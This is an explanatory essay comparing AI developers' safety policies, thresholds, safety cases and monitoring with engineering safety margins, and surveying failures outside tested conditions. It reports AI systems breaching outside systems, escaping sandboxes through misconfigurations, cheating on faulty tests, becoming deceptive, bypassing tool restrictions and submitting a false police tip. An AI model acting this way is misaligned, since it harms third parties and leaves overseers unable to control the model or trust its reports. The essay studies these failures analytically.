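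## What safety margins do AI developers use?

Since 2023, AI companies have published policies on when they will add safeguards to a model, hold it back or stop training it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. These policies are the closest thing AI has to a boiler code. Some have included a "safety buffer".

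We can compare a buffer with an engineer's margin by treating a model's ability as the load S. The strength R is the level of ability at which the developer's safeguards would no longer keep serious harm acceptably unlikely. Measuring the gap between S and R requires a unit of ability.

### Capability thresholds

Nine of the twelve policies use capability thresholds. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared, a model reaches the lower weapons threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each kind of danger. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In biology, a model is at the High level if it gives novices "meaningful"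 help compared with the tools they had in 2021.

A developer may add safeguards at a level below the one where the real danger begins, but nobody has defined a unit for the gap between them. When a threshold uses words like "significantly" and "meaningful", a panel of experts can judge which side of it a model is on, but not how far away the model is. In its policy, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the science of risk assessment is young. That is a fair reason to use them, but without a unit nobody can tell whether the gap is smaller this year than last year.

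Companies have sometimes treated a model as dangerous before they were sure it was. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent two months later. These precautions are sensible and work like a safety margin, though the size of that margin is unknown.

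A few companies set numerical limits. In its August 2025 policy, xAI aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests they should refuse. The load is the rate of harmful answers, the strength is the 5 percent limit, and the unit is percentage points. But nobody derived the limit from how much harm a 5 percent rate would cause, and an attacker can keep repeating a request that the model has refused.

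### Testing at fixed steps

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came closest to a safety factor. The company promised to test a model each time its *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) grew fourfold during training. It also promised to test every three months, to account for better ways of using the model. It designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger.

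The load here is the effective compute already spent on the model, the strength is the amount that would make it dangerous, and the gap is a ratio. Suppose a model reaches the warning level just after a test. The next test comes at no more than four times that amount, and the danger begins at six times:

remaining factor = 6 / 4 = 1.5

Aircraft happen to have the same safety factor, but nobody had measured how dangerous abilities grow with computing power. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, six times the compute would lower the loss of a model like Chinchilla from 1.97 to about 1.93. Nobody can work out from a drop of 0.04 what the model would learn about making weapons.

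OpenAI's first framework included tests at every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its three-month testing interval with six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. As Time magazine reported, the company dropped its promise to stop unless adequate safeguards were ready, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors went on. It now assesses all its relevant models in periodic reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July and argues that they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The margin is now a judgement about probability instead of a multiple of computing power, which is closer to what people want to know but much harder for an outsider to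 check.

### Abilities that tests miss

For an AI model, the load is the ability that a determined user could bring out, and the strength is the ability needed to do harm. A test can understate the load because a model may do better with different instructions, extra tools or a little more training. Seven of the twelve policies commit the developer to *elicitation*, which means trying hard to bring out everything a model can do. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, testers worked on versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and informally forecast how much results might improve before the next full round of tests. The policy gave no figure or unit for the margin between load and strength.

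In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would match the benefit of various improvements made after training, such as better prompting or tool use. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. A single improvement of this kind could therefore use up Anthropic's entire sixfold buffer without anyone training a larger model.

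Sometimes the tests are too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR relied instead on trends and information from Anthropic, and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on it because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had based its safeguards on its own estimate of the model's abilities and left too little margin for error.

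### The margin in the European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is the only one of these documents that makes a safety margin a general requirement. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused.

A signatory first defines tiers of risk for each danger. According to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

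- the model's abilities may improve after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to bring out an ability;
- safeguards may not work, because someone gets round them or switches them off.

The load is the risk the company estimates, and the strength is the highest risk it considers acceptable. The code requires the company to choose an appropriate margin and justify it, but doesn't define a unit or a minimum size. The code's list is still useful because a regulator can ask what a company has allowed for each item, and because the third item covers something that capability thresholds leave out.

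Companies may also end up with two sets of limits. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the European and Californian rules, and explains there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

### The argument from inability

Since no margin has an agreed size, developers increasingly defend their decisions with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues identified four kinds of argument that a developer can make for an AI model's safety. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, that it could do harm but can be trusted not to, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

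Inability is the simplest of the four. Arthur Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for applying it to cyberattacks, and the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. List the ways in which the model could help to cause the harm.
2. For each one, choose a test task that is no harder than the real attack.
3. Show that the model fails the task even when skilled testers help it as much as they can.
4. Conclude that the model can't do the real thing.

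Let a be the ability that the tests measured, e the ability they missed, g the growth expected before the next assessment and h the ability needed for the harm. The argument works if:

a + e + g < h

This is the S < R condition again, with two allowances added to the load. It is a good example of engineering adequacy because it requires no theory of intelligence and no view about the model's goals. Similarly, people can know that a calculator can't design a virus without a deep understanding of calculators.

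The argument depends on knowing, in step 2, which tasks are at least as easy as the real attack. That ranking is uncertain for general models, which can prove theorems yet fail at tasks that look simpler. A model that fails a task alone may also be very useful to a criminal who can do the part it can't. Once the model passes the tasks, the argument no longer works, and a developer who relied on the model's inability needs another defence, possibly within weeks.

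### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's report makes eight main claims about *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them deliberately undermine oversight. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because if a model can't hide bad behaviour, the absence of any observed catastrophic behaviour is good evidence that there is little to find.

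This dependence matters when a developer relies on several defences. Suppose, as an invented example, that alignment tests and monitoring each miss one dangerous model in ten. If they fail independently, one in a hundred gets past both. But if there is also a one-in-20 chance that the model can deceive both, about six in a hundred get past. Improving either defence would then help little, because most of the risk comes from their shared assumption that the model cannot deceive them. Anthropic lists this assumption first among the report's limitations, followed by the possibility that abilities change suddenly with scale.

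In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three of its researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

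The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. If the reviewers are right, the July models were safe mostly because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous, and Anthropic is working hard to make their successors more capable. Unlike a boilermaker's safety margin, this one would shrink each time the product improves.

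A second review covered AI that speeds up AI research, for which Anthropic's threshold was progress at twice the pace without AI. This threshold is quantitative, but the pace without AI can only be estimated. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had meanwhile updated this threshold and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. ASME also changed its safety factor for boilers, but it had burst tests and decades of service records to support the change.

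### Eight months of cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges show how quickly models can gain abilities they lacked. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

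The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy in every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs imply with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is at least 78 percent.

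*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to stay unbeaten "for a lot longer." The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That article also cautions that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, that no security team fought back, and that a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to attack.

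A safety case that relied on a model failing at Zero Energy would have held for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for GPT-6 Astra. A pass-or-fail test gives little warning of such a change, because a model that almost succeeds gets the same result as one that cannot start the task.

METR's time horizons, which have been doubling about every 3.6 months, give a rough idea of how long a margin might last. If a dangerous ability grew at the same pace, then:

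months until the margin is gone = 3.6 × log₂(factor)

Growth at this pace would use up a safety factor of 1.5 in about two months and a factor of 4 in about seven. METR published its October review 14 weeks after the date that Anthropic's report covers, and at this pace abilities would have grown by about 85 percent by then. Cyber skills may grow faster or slower than the time horizons METR measures, but a developer who relies on a model being unable to do harm has to reassess it far more often than an inspector reassesses a boiler.

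### The critics

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, think that developers claim more confidence than tests can justify. They argued in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024) that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper limit, because a model that fails a task may succeed when someone finds a better way to use it. METR's trouble with Mythos 5 supports their argument, although failure after testers have made a serious effort to help the model is still some evidence of a limit. The argument is weakest for very limited models and strongest for the most capable ones, which matter most and may also recognise that they are being tested.

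Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies have lowered the standard for safety. In a 2025 paper, they contrasted AI with nuclear power, where society settled on levels of acceptable risk and engineers must show that a plant meets them. AI companies, they argued, have replaced established safety terms and methods with vague ones of their own, and have justified looser limits by pointing to an arms race and to speculative existential risks. They disagree sharply with MIRI about how seriously to take those risks. A company can't answer their objection by showing that its model is below its own threshold, because they object to who set the threshold and how.

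Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about critical systems such as flight controls. They worry that AI developers haven't worked out how much risk is tolerable, and that they define the system too narrowly, as the model without everything it connects to. Critical systems also need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday software, and applying more of the ordinary methods doesn't make them rigorous enough. Above all, they say, the field lacks theories for assuring a model's behaviour.

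Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out most of the method. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep working on it until the system is retired. They list hazards, try to remove them, reduce the risk from those they can't remove, and record who accepted the remaining risk. AI developers mostly write safety cases when a model is finished, and argue that it is safe because they can't find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash."

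They also find problems of detail, such as in the cyber inability template, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, without an argument for why the evidence supports it. They propose that a developer first consider whether to change the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, then train the model to refuse, then add further safeguards, and record the remaining risk.

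This is good advice, and much of it needs no new science. But engineers can make an aircraft engine safe through design because they can predict the effects of their decisions. A developer who removes dangerous text from the training data still has to test the finished model to find out how much dangerous information it can provide. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will probably not work for such systems.

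### The developers' defence

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

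On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can no longer argue that the model is too weak to attack such systems, so its safety case has to rest on safeguards.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains how safety margins are meant to work at three stages: research, use by employees and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. This is a little like load-testing a beam, except that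 the company has to repeat the test whenever the models improve. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught one using a configuration error to get limited internet access.

OpenAI's best evidence that it enforces its standards is its decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters reported that, according to the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI says that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases but gives it more confidence in them.

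Holding back a finished product is expensive, and a company that only wanted to look careful would probably have avoided it. But that decision doesn't reveal the company's safety margin. GPT-6.2 Astra passed and came out in November, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much it passed. Repeated attempts also weaken a test. If a test misses one bad model in ten and a developer submits five bad versions, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will pass. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be a better model, but tests the developer didn't use while fixing the earlier one would be more convincing evidence.

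OpenAI's monitoring may offer a safety margin that can be measured in time. The load is the time a safeguard takes to work, and the strength is the time a model needs to do serious damage. Constantin reports that the new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and uses about 20 percent extra computing power. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. The fastest attack on Zero Energy took 318 minutes, so the safety factor for an attack of that kind is about 10, though the time people need to decide would lower it.

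Engineers can measure both times in minutes and track how the gap changes. But a model can do some damage, such as sending out stolen data, long before it controls a whole network. The factor also depends on the monitor noticing the activity, and it will fall as models get faster.

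## How do systems fail outside the conditions they were tested in?

A good test record supports the claim that S < R only in the conditions somebody tested. When a system leaves that range, it can fail for several different reasons:

- the designers left a failure mode out of the calculation;
- the calculation used an assumption that was false in the new conditions;
- the system learned a pattern that matches the truth only within the range of its training data;
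- an opponent searched for its weak point;
- parts that behaved well alone changed one another's behaviour;
- someone altered the system after the tests.

Extra margin prevents some of these failures and is useless against others.

### A bridge that was strong enough

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Three engineers investigated the collapse for the federal government and reported their findings in Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*. They called the bridge "well designed and built to resist safely all static forces, including wind" (quoted in Structure magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*). Static forces are steady ones, and the steady push of a 42-mile-an-hour wind was far too weak to break the bridge.

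The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a main span 2,800 feet long, but its stiffening girders were only 8 feet deep. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, the engineers who investigated the bridge's collapse blamed "excessive flexibility" above all. They also found that the solid girders and deck acted like a wing, and that engineers understood little about aerodynamic forces.

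Structure magazine explains that the wind at the site lacked the regular rhythm needed for resonance, which many people think was the cause. Resonance occurs when regular pushes arrive in time with a natural swing, as when a parent pushes a child on a swing. Swirls of air did peel off the deck about once a second, but that was too often to match the deck's twisting, which took five seconds back and forth.

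The twisting itself made the wind push harder. As the deck tilted, it changed the flow of air around it, and in a strong enough wind the changed flow fed energy back into the motion. In a simple model, with θ for the angle of twist:

Iθ″ + (c − a)θ′ + kθ = 0

I is the deck's resistance to being turned, k is its stiffness, and c is its damping, the rate at which friction drains energy from the motion. The wind adds energy at the rate a, which rises with wind speed. The swings shrink if a is less than c, but if a is greater than c, they grow until something limits them or the deck breaks.

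The deck's strength doesn't appear in this equation. If each swing were 5 percent larger than the one before (an invented figure), a deck that could survive twice as much twist would last only 14 more swings, or 70 seconds. The real twisting levelled off and the deck held for about an hour, so a much stronger deck might have survived that morning, but building one would have been an expensive way to solve the problem.

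A margin would have helped if it had been in the wind speed at which a overtakes c. Engineers can raise this speed with a stiffer deck or one that lets air through. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, had open trusses 33 feet deep, and engineers had tested models of it in a wind tunnel. They only had to know which quantity to measure, so they could do this without a complete theory of the collapse. Specialists went on arguing about the details for decades.

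Engineers could have learned sooner that wind could destroy the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Excell's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* summarises a report in The Engineer that wind had already wrecked lighter, shorter suspension bridges, but that nobody realised it could do the same to one this large. The new bridge had also bounced in the wind since it opened, but people got used to this warning, as they did to the burned O-rings before the Challenger disaster.

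### The wrong kind of lithium

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It had a yield of 15 megatons. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers had expected 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8.

The bomb's fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Up to 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, when a neutron hits it:

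lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium

The tritium then fuses with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. Most of the remaining lithium was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute very little. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 too:

lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + slower neutron

This reaction also makes tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions, so material the designers had treated as nearly inert became fuel. The extra fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the bomb's uranium casing. The casing supplied 10 of the 15 megatons.

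Brookings' *Castle Bravo the largest U.S. nuclear explosion* gives the same cause and says the scientists were shocked. The laboratory that designed the bomb had correctly calculated in the 1940s that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, so its physicists were hardly careless. But their predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed only for errors they had thought of. They assumed that lithium-7 hardly mattered, and the range did not account for how wrong that assumption might be.

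A larger margin would have helped here, even without better physics. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage rises roughly with the cube root of the yield, so multiplying the yield by 2.5 increases that distance by only 36 percent. A bunker placed 50 percent farther away than a 6-megaton blast required would have been far enough from a 20-megaton one. Fallout was harder to guard against, because its quantity rises more nearly in proportion to the yield and where it lands depends on the wind. It fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died. The organisers could have cleared a much larger area without knowing anything about lithium-7, but to predict the yield they needed to know how it responds to fast neutrons.

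### Patterns that hold only inside the range

Bravo's designers had written down their assumption about lithium, so they could find and correct it. A trained network's assumptions are implicit in its parameters and can stay hidden until exposed by *distribution shift*, a systematic difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on.

The sine function gives a simple example of this kind of failure. For small angles, measured in radians, the sine of an angle is almost equal to the angle. At 10 degrees the two differ by half a percent. A network that learns "the sine equals the angle" from slightly noisy data below 10 degrees will do very well on any test in that range, but at 90 degrees its answer will be 57 percent too high. More data from below 10 degrees would hardly help.

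Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for this problem in a network that predicted the paths of planets. Johannes Kepler had described those paths accurately in the early seventeenth century, without knowing what caused them. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers comets, tides and spacecraft, so a network that had learned it could use it for other problems. Vafa and colleagues gave the network a small amount of new information and examined how it extrapolated. It predicted the paths very well. But when they had it predict forces and searched for a formula that fitted its answers, they got a nonsensical law.

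*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that this happened even with a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model, and 20 billion tokens of training data, and looks for the explanation in the network's inductive biases. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that did better on their method did better when retrained for new tasks that depended on the same underlying laws. The method could therefore help a developer predict which models will transfer well, but only in subjects where somebody already knows the right law.

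Weather forecasting is a more practical case, because the rarest storms do the most damage. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They removed every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above from one version's training data, then tested that version on category 5 storms. It could not forecast them accurately. The strongest cyclone winds in its training data were about 110 miles an hour, and a category 5 storm has winds of at least 157. The force of wind rises with the square of its speed, so a category 5 storm's winds exert at least twice the force.

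All the versions scored about equally well on global weather. Strong cyclones are so rare that failing on them barely changes the average, so the overall score alone gave no reason to distrust the faulty version.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the network with strong cyclones removed from the training data for only one ocean basin at a time. These versions had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. The team's later paper on Dubai's record rainfall in 2024 calls this kind of transfer "translocation". The network could forecast a familiar kind of storm in a new place, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones.

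Weather forecasting shows the same pattern. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted storm tracks better overall than conventional models, which calculate the weather from the laws of physics. It did worse than those models on the rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, states a broader result in its title.

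A forecaster who knows that a model underestimates strong storms can add a margin to its wind speeds, but first has to discover the fault. A margin would not fix the network that predicted the motion of planets, because the error from a nonsensical force law varies. Engineers already have a good theory of weather, so they can run a physics-based model alongside the AI model and treat a large disagreement as a warning.

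### An opponent who searches for the weak point

Unlike the weather that a forecasting model predicts, a human opponent may deliberately look for the situations a system handles worst. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person. Their program won most of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could easily beat it.

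Researchers beat the Go program KataGo by getting it to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo failed to defend the ring until it was too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player named Kellin Pelrine, learned to do this without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023.

KataGo's enormous advantage over human players was in average skill against normal opponents. More thinking time did not remove its weakness to the attack, which could still win when KataGo's search made up to 10 million visits to possible positions before each move.

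KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. An updated attack won 65 percent of games against a version from December 2023. The main developer then added more positions, and the attackers trained another program, which built a larger and longer ring. This program won 56 percent of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. Using a different type of network from KataGo's didn't stop newly trained attackers either.

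After the retraining, attackers won less often than they had against the original program, but KataGo resisted known attacks much better than new ones. The rules of Go are completely known and fit on a page, so the failure did not come from a poor understanding of the game. The developers lacked an account of what the network had learned about it. The nearest thing to a useful safety margin would be a restriction on opponents, such as a limit on how many practice games a stranger may play. That would only slow the search for weaknesses, and an attacker who can get a copy of the program can practise in private.

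### Agents that cheat together

Companies increasingly use AI agents in teams but test many of the models alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined whether agents behave the same way in both settings. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

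When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code, labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33 percent cheated, although the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence, given only to the teams, stating that any code that passed the tests they could see would count as accepted. Lone agents who received that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

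Ninety-four percent of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test, so it would be sensible to keep rejected code out of the record.

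Making each agent more honest would help less than one might expect. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 69 percent

Lowering each agent's chance of cheating to 1 percent reduces the chance that at least one agent in a group of 16 cheats to 15 percent. But with 256 agents, that chance rises to 92 percent, and one agent cheating may be enough to lead the others to cheat.

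Vaid therefore also measured how cheating spreads. In each of 12 networks of 256 agents, one agent cheated in every round, and each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, or about 40 percent growth per round. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was only 12 percent. As with an infection, cheating dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. A developer could use that rule to limit cheating, by cutting links between agents or adding warnings, without knowing why any particular agent cheats.

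The results varied widely between models and problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the experiments don't measure how often this happens in companies. But a developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna on its own would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

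### A narrow change with broad effects

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it a little further on examples of one kind of task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the model then behaved badly in tasks unrelated to code, an effect the researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Some of its answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity. Nature Asia reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original.

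Part of the explanation is simple mathematics. The same parameters θ produce a model's answers on every subject. If fine-tuning changes them by a small amount Δ, the output for any input x changes by roughly:

f(x; θ + Δ) − f(x; θ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ) · Δ

Fine-tuning a model to change its answers about code adjusts weights that also affect its other answers. An answer about philosophy stays the same only if its gradient with respect to the weights is at right angles to the adjustment, and nothing in the training ensures that. Changing one beam in a bridge also shifts the load on the others, but an engineer can calculate by how much.

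This doesn't explain why the new answers were malicious instead of merely odd. The apparent purpose of the code seems to matter, because the model did not become broadly misaligned when the training examples included a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that they associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. They could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting this activity, and a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal answers.

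Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) describes research that compared two ways a model can fit bad training examples, by learning to misbehave only on the narrow task or by learning to misbehave in general. The general solution had a lower loss and was more stable, so training tended towards it. Before the original experiments, the researchers had asked AI safety experts to predict the result, and the experts failed to do so.

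Failures outside the tested conditions may be getting easier to predict. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before any fine-tuning and used it to partly predict how well aligned the model's answers to those questions would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activity in similar directions for the training examples and the unrelated test questions, as one would expect if both depend on the same Δ.

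A larger margin in the original model's tests would not have helped, because those tests were run before the model was changed. Developers can test again after every change, as inspectors do after a boiler repair, but a developer who had changed only how a model writes code would have had little reason to ask it about philosophy. A better theory would help most in such cases, and Betley and colleagues call for "a mature science of alignment" that can predict these effects.

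### What the instructions left out

Some failures that AI companies reported in 2026 had simpler causes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used URL-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

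In July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone in the area who matched the description, although the site contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

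This resembles the mistake at Tacoma, where engineers checked a list of dangers that left out the one that destroyed the bridge. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer limits on tasks might have prevented some of the failures, but also notes that ambiguous tasks come up every day in ordinary use. A longer list of bans would still leave gaps. It would be safer to allow only named actions, or to give the model a browser that can't send anything.

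Clearer instructions would not have prevented every case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Developers train agents to finish difficult jobs, so they want some persistence. Anthropic is changing its training to make persistence less likely to turn into rule-breaking, but nobody has a theory that predicts when it will.

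A faster monitor would have limited the embarrassment but not prevented the false tip, because submitting a form takes a second. Anthropic told the police about the tip 81 days later. The police website had marked it as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

In four earlier incidents, testers were mistaken about the conditions of their tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it and the models were online. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed a batch that contained the fourth. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious. Checking that the test network was disconnected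 would have prevented these break-ins, and that did not require a theory of intelligence.

### Extrapolation often works

It would be wrong to conclude that AI systems always fail when they leave their tested range. In a literal sense they leave it all the time. Suppose someone describes each request by d independent numbers, and a model has already seen n requests. The chance that a new request falls between the smallest and largest earlier values on all d numbers is:

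((n − 1)/(n + 1))ᵈ

With 10,000 earlier requests, each described by 10,000 numbers, about 86 percent of new requests fall outside the earlier range on at least one number. Models handle most such novelty without trouble, and their new mathematical proofs go well beyond it.

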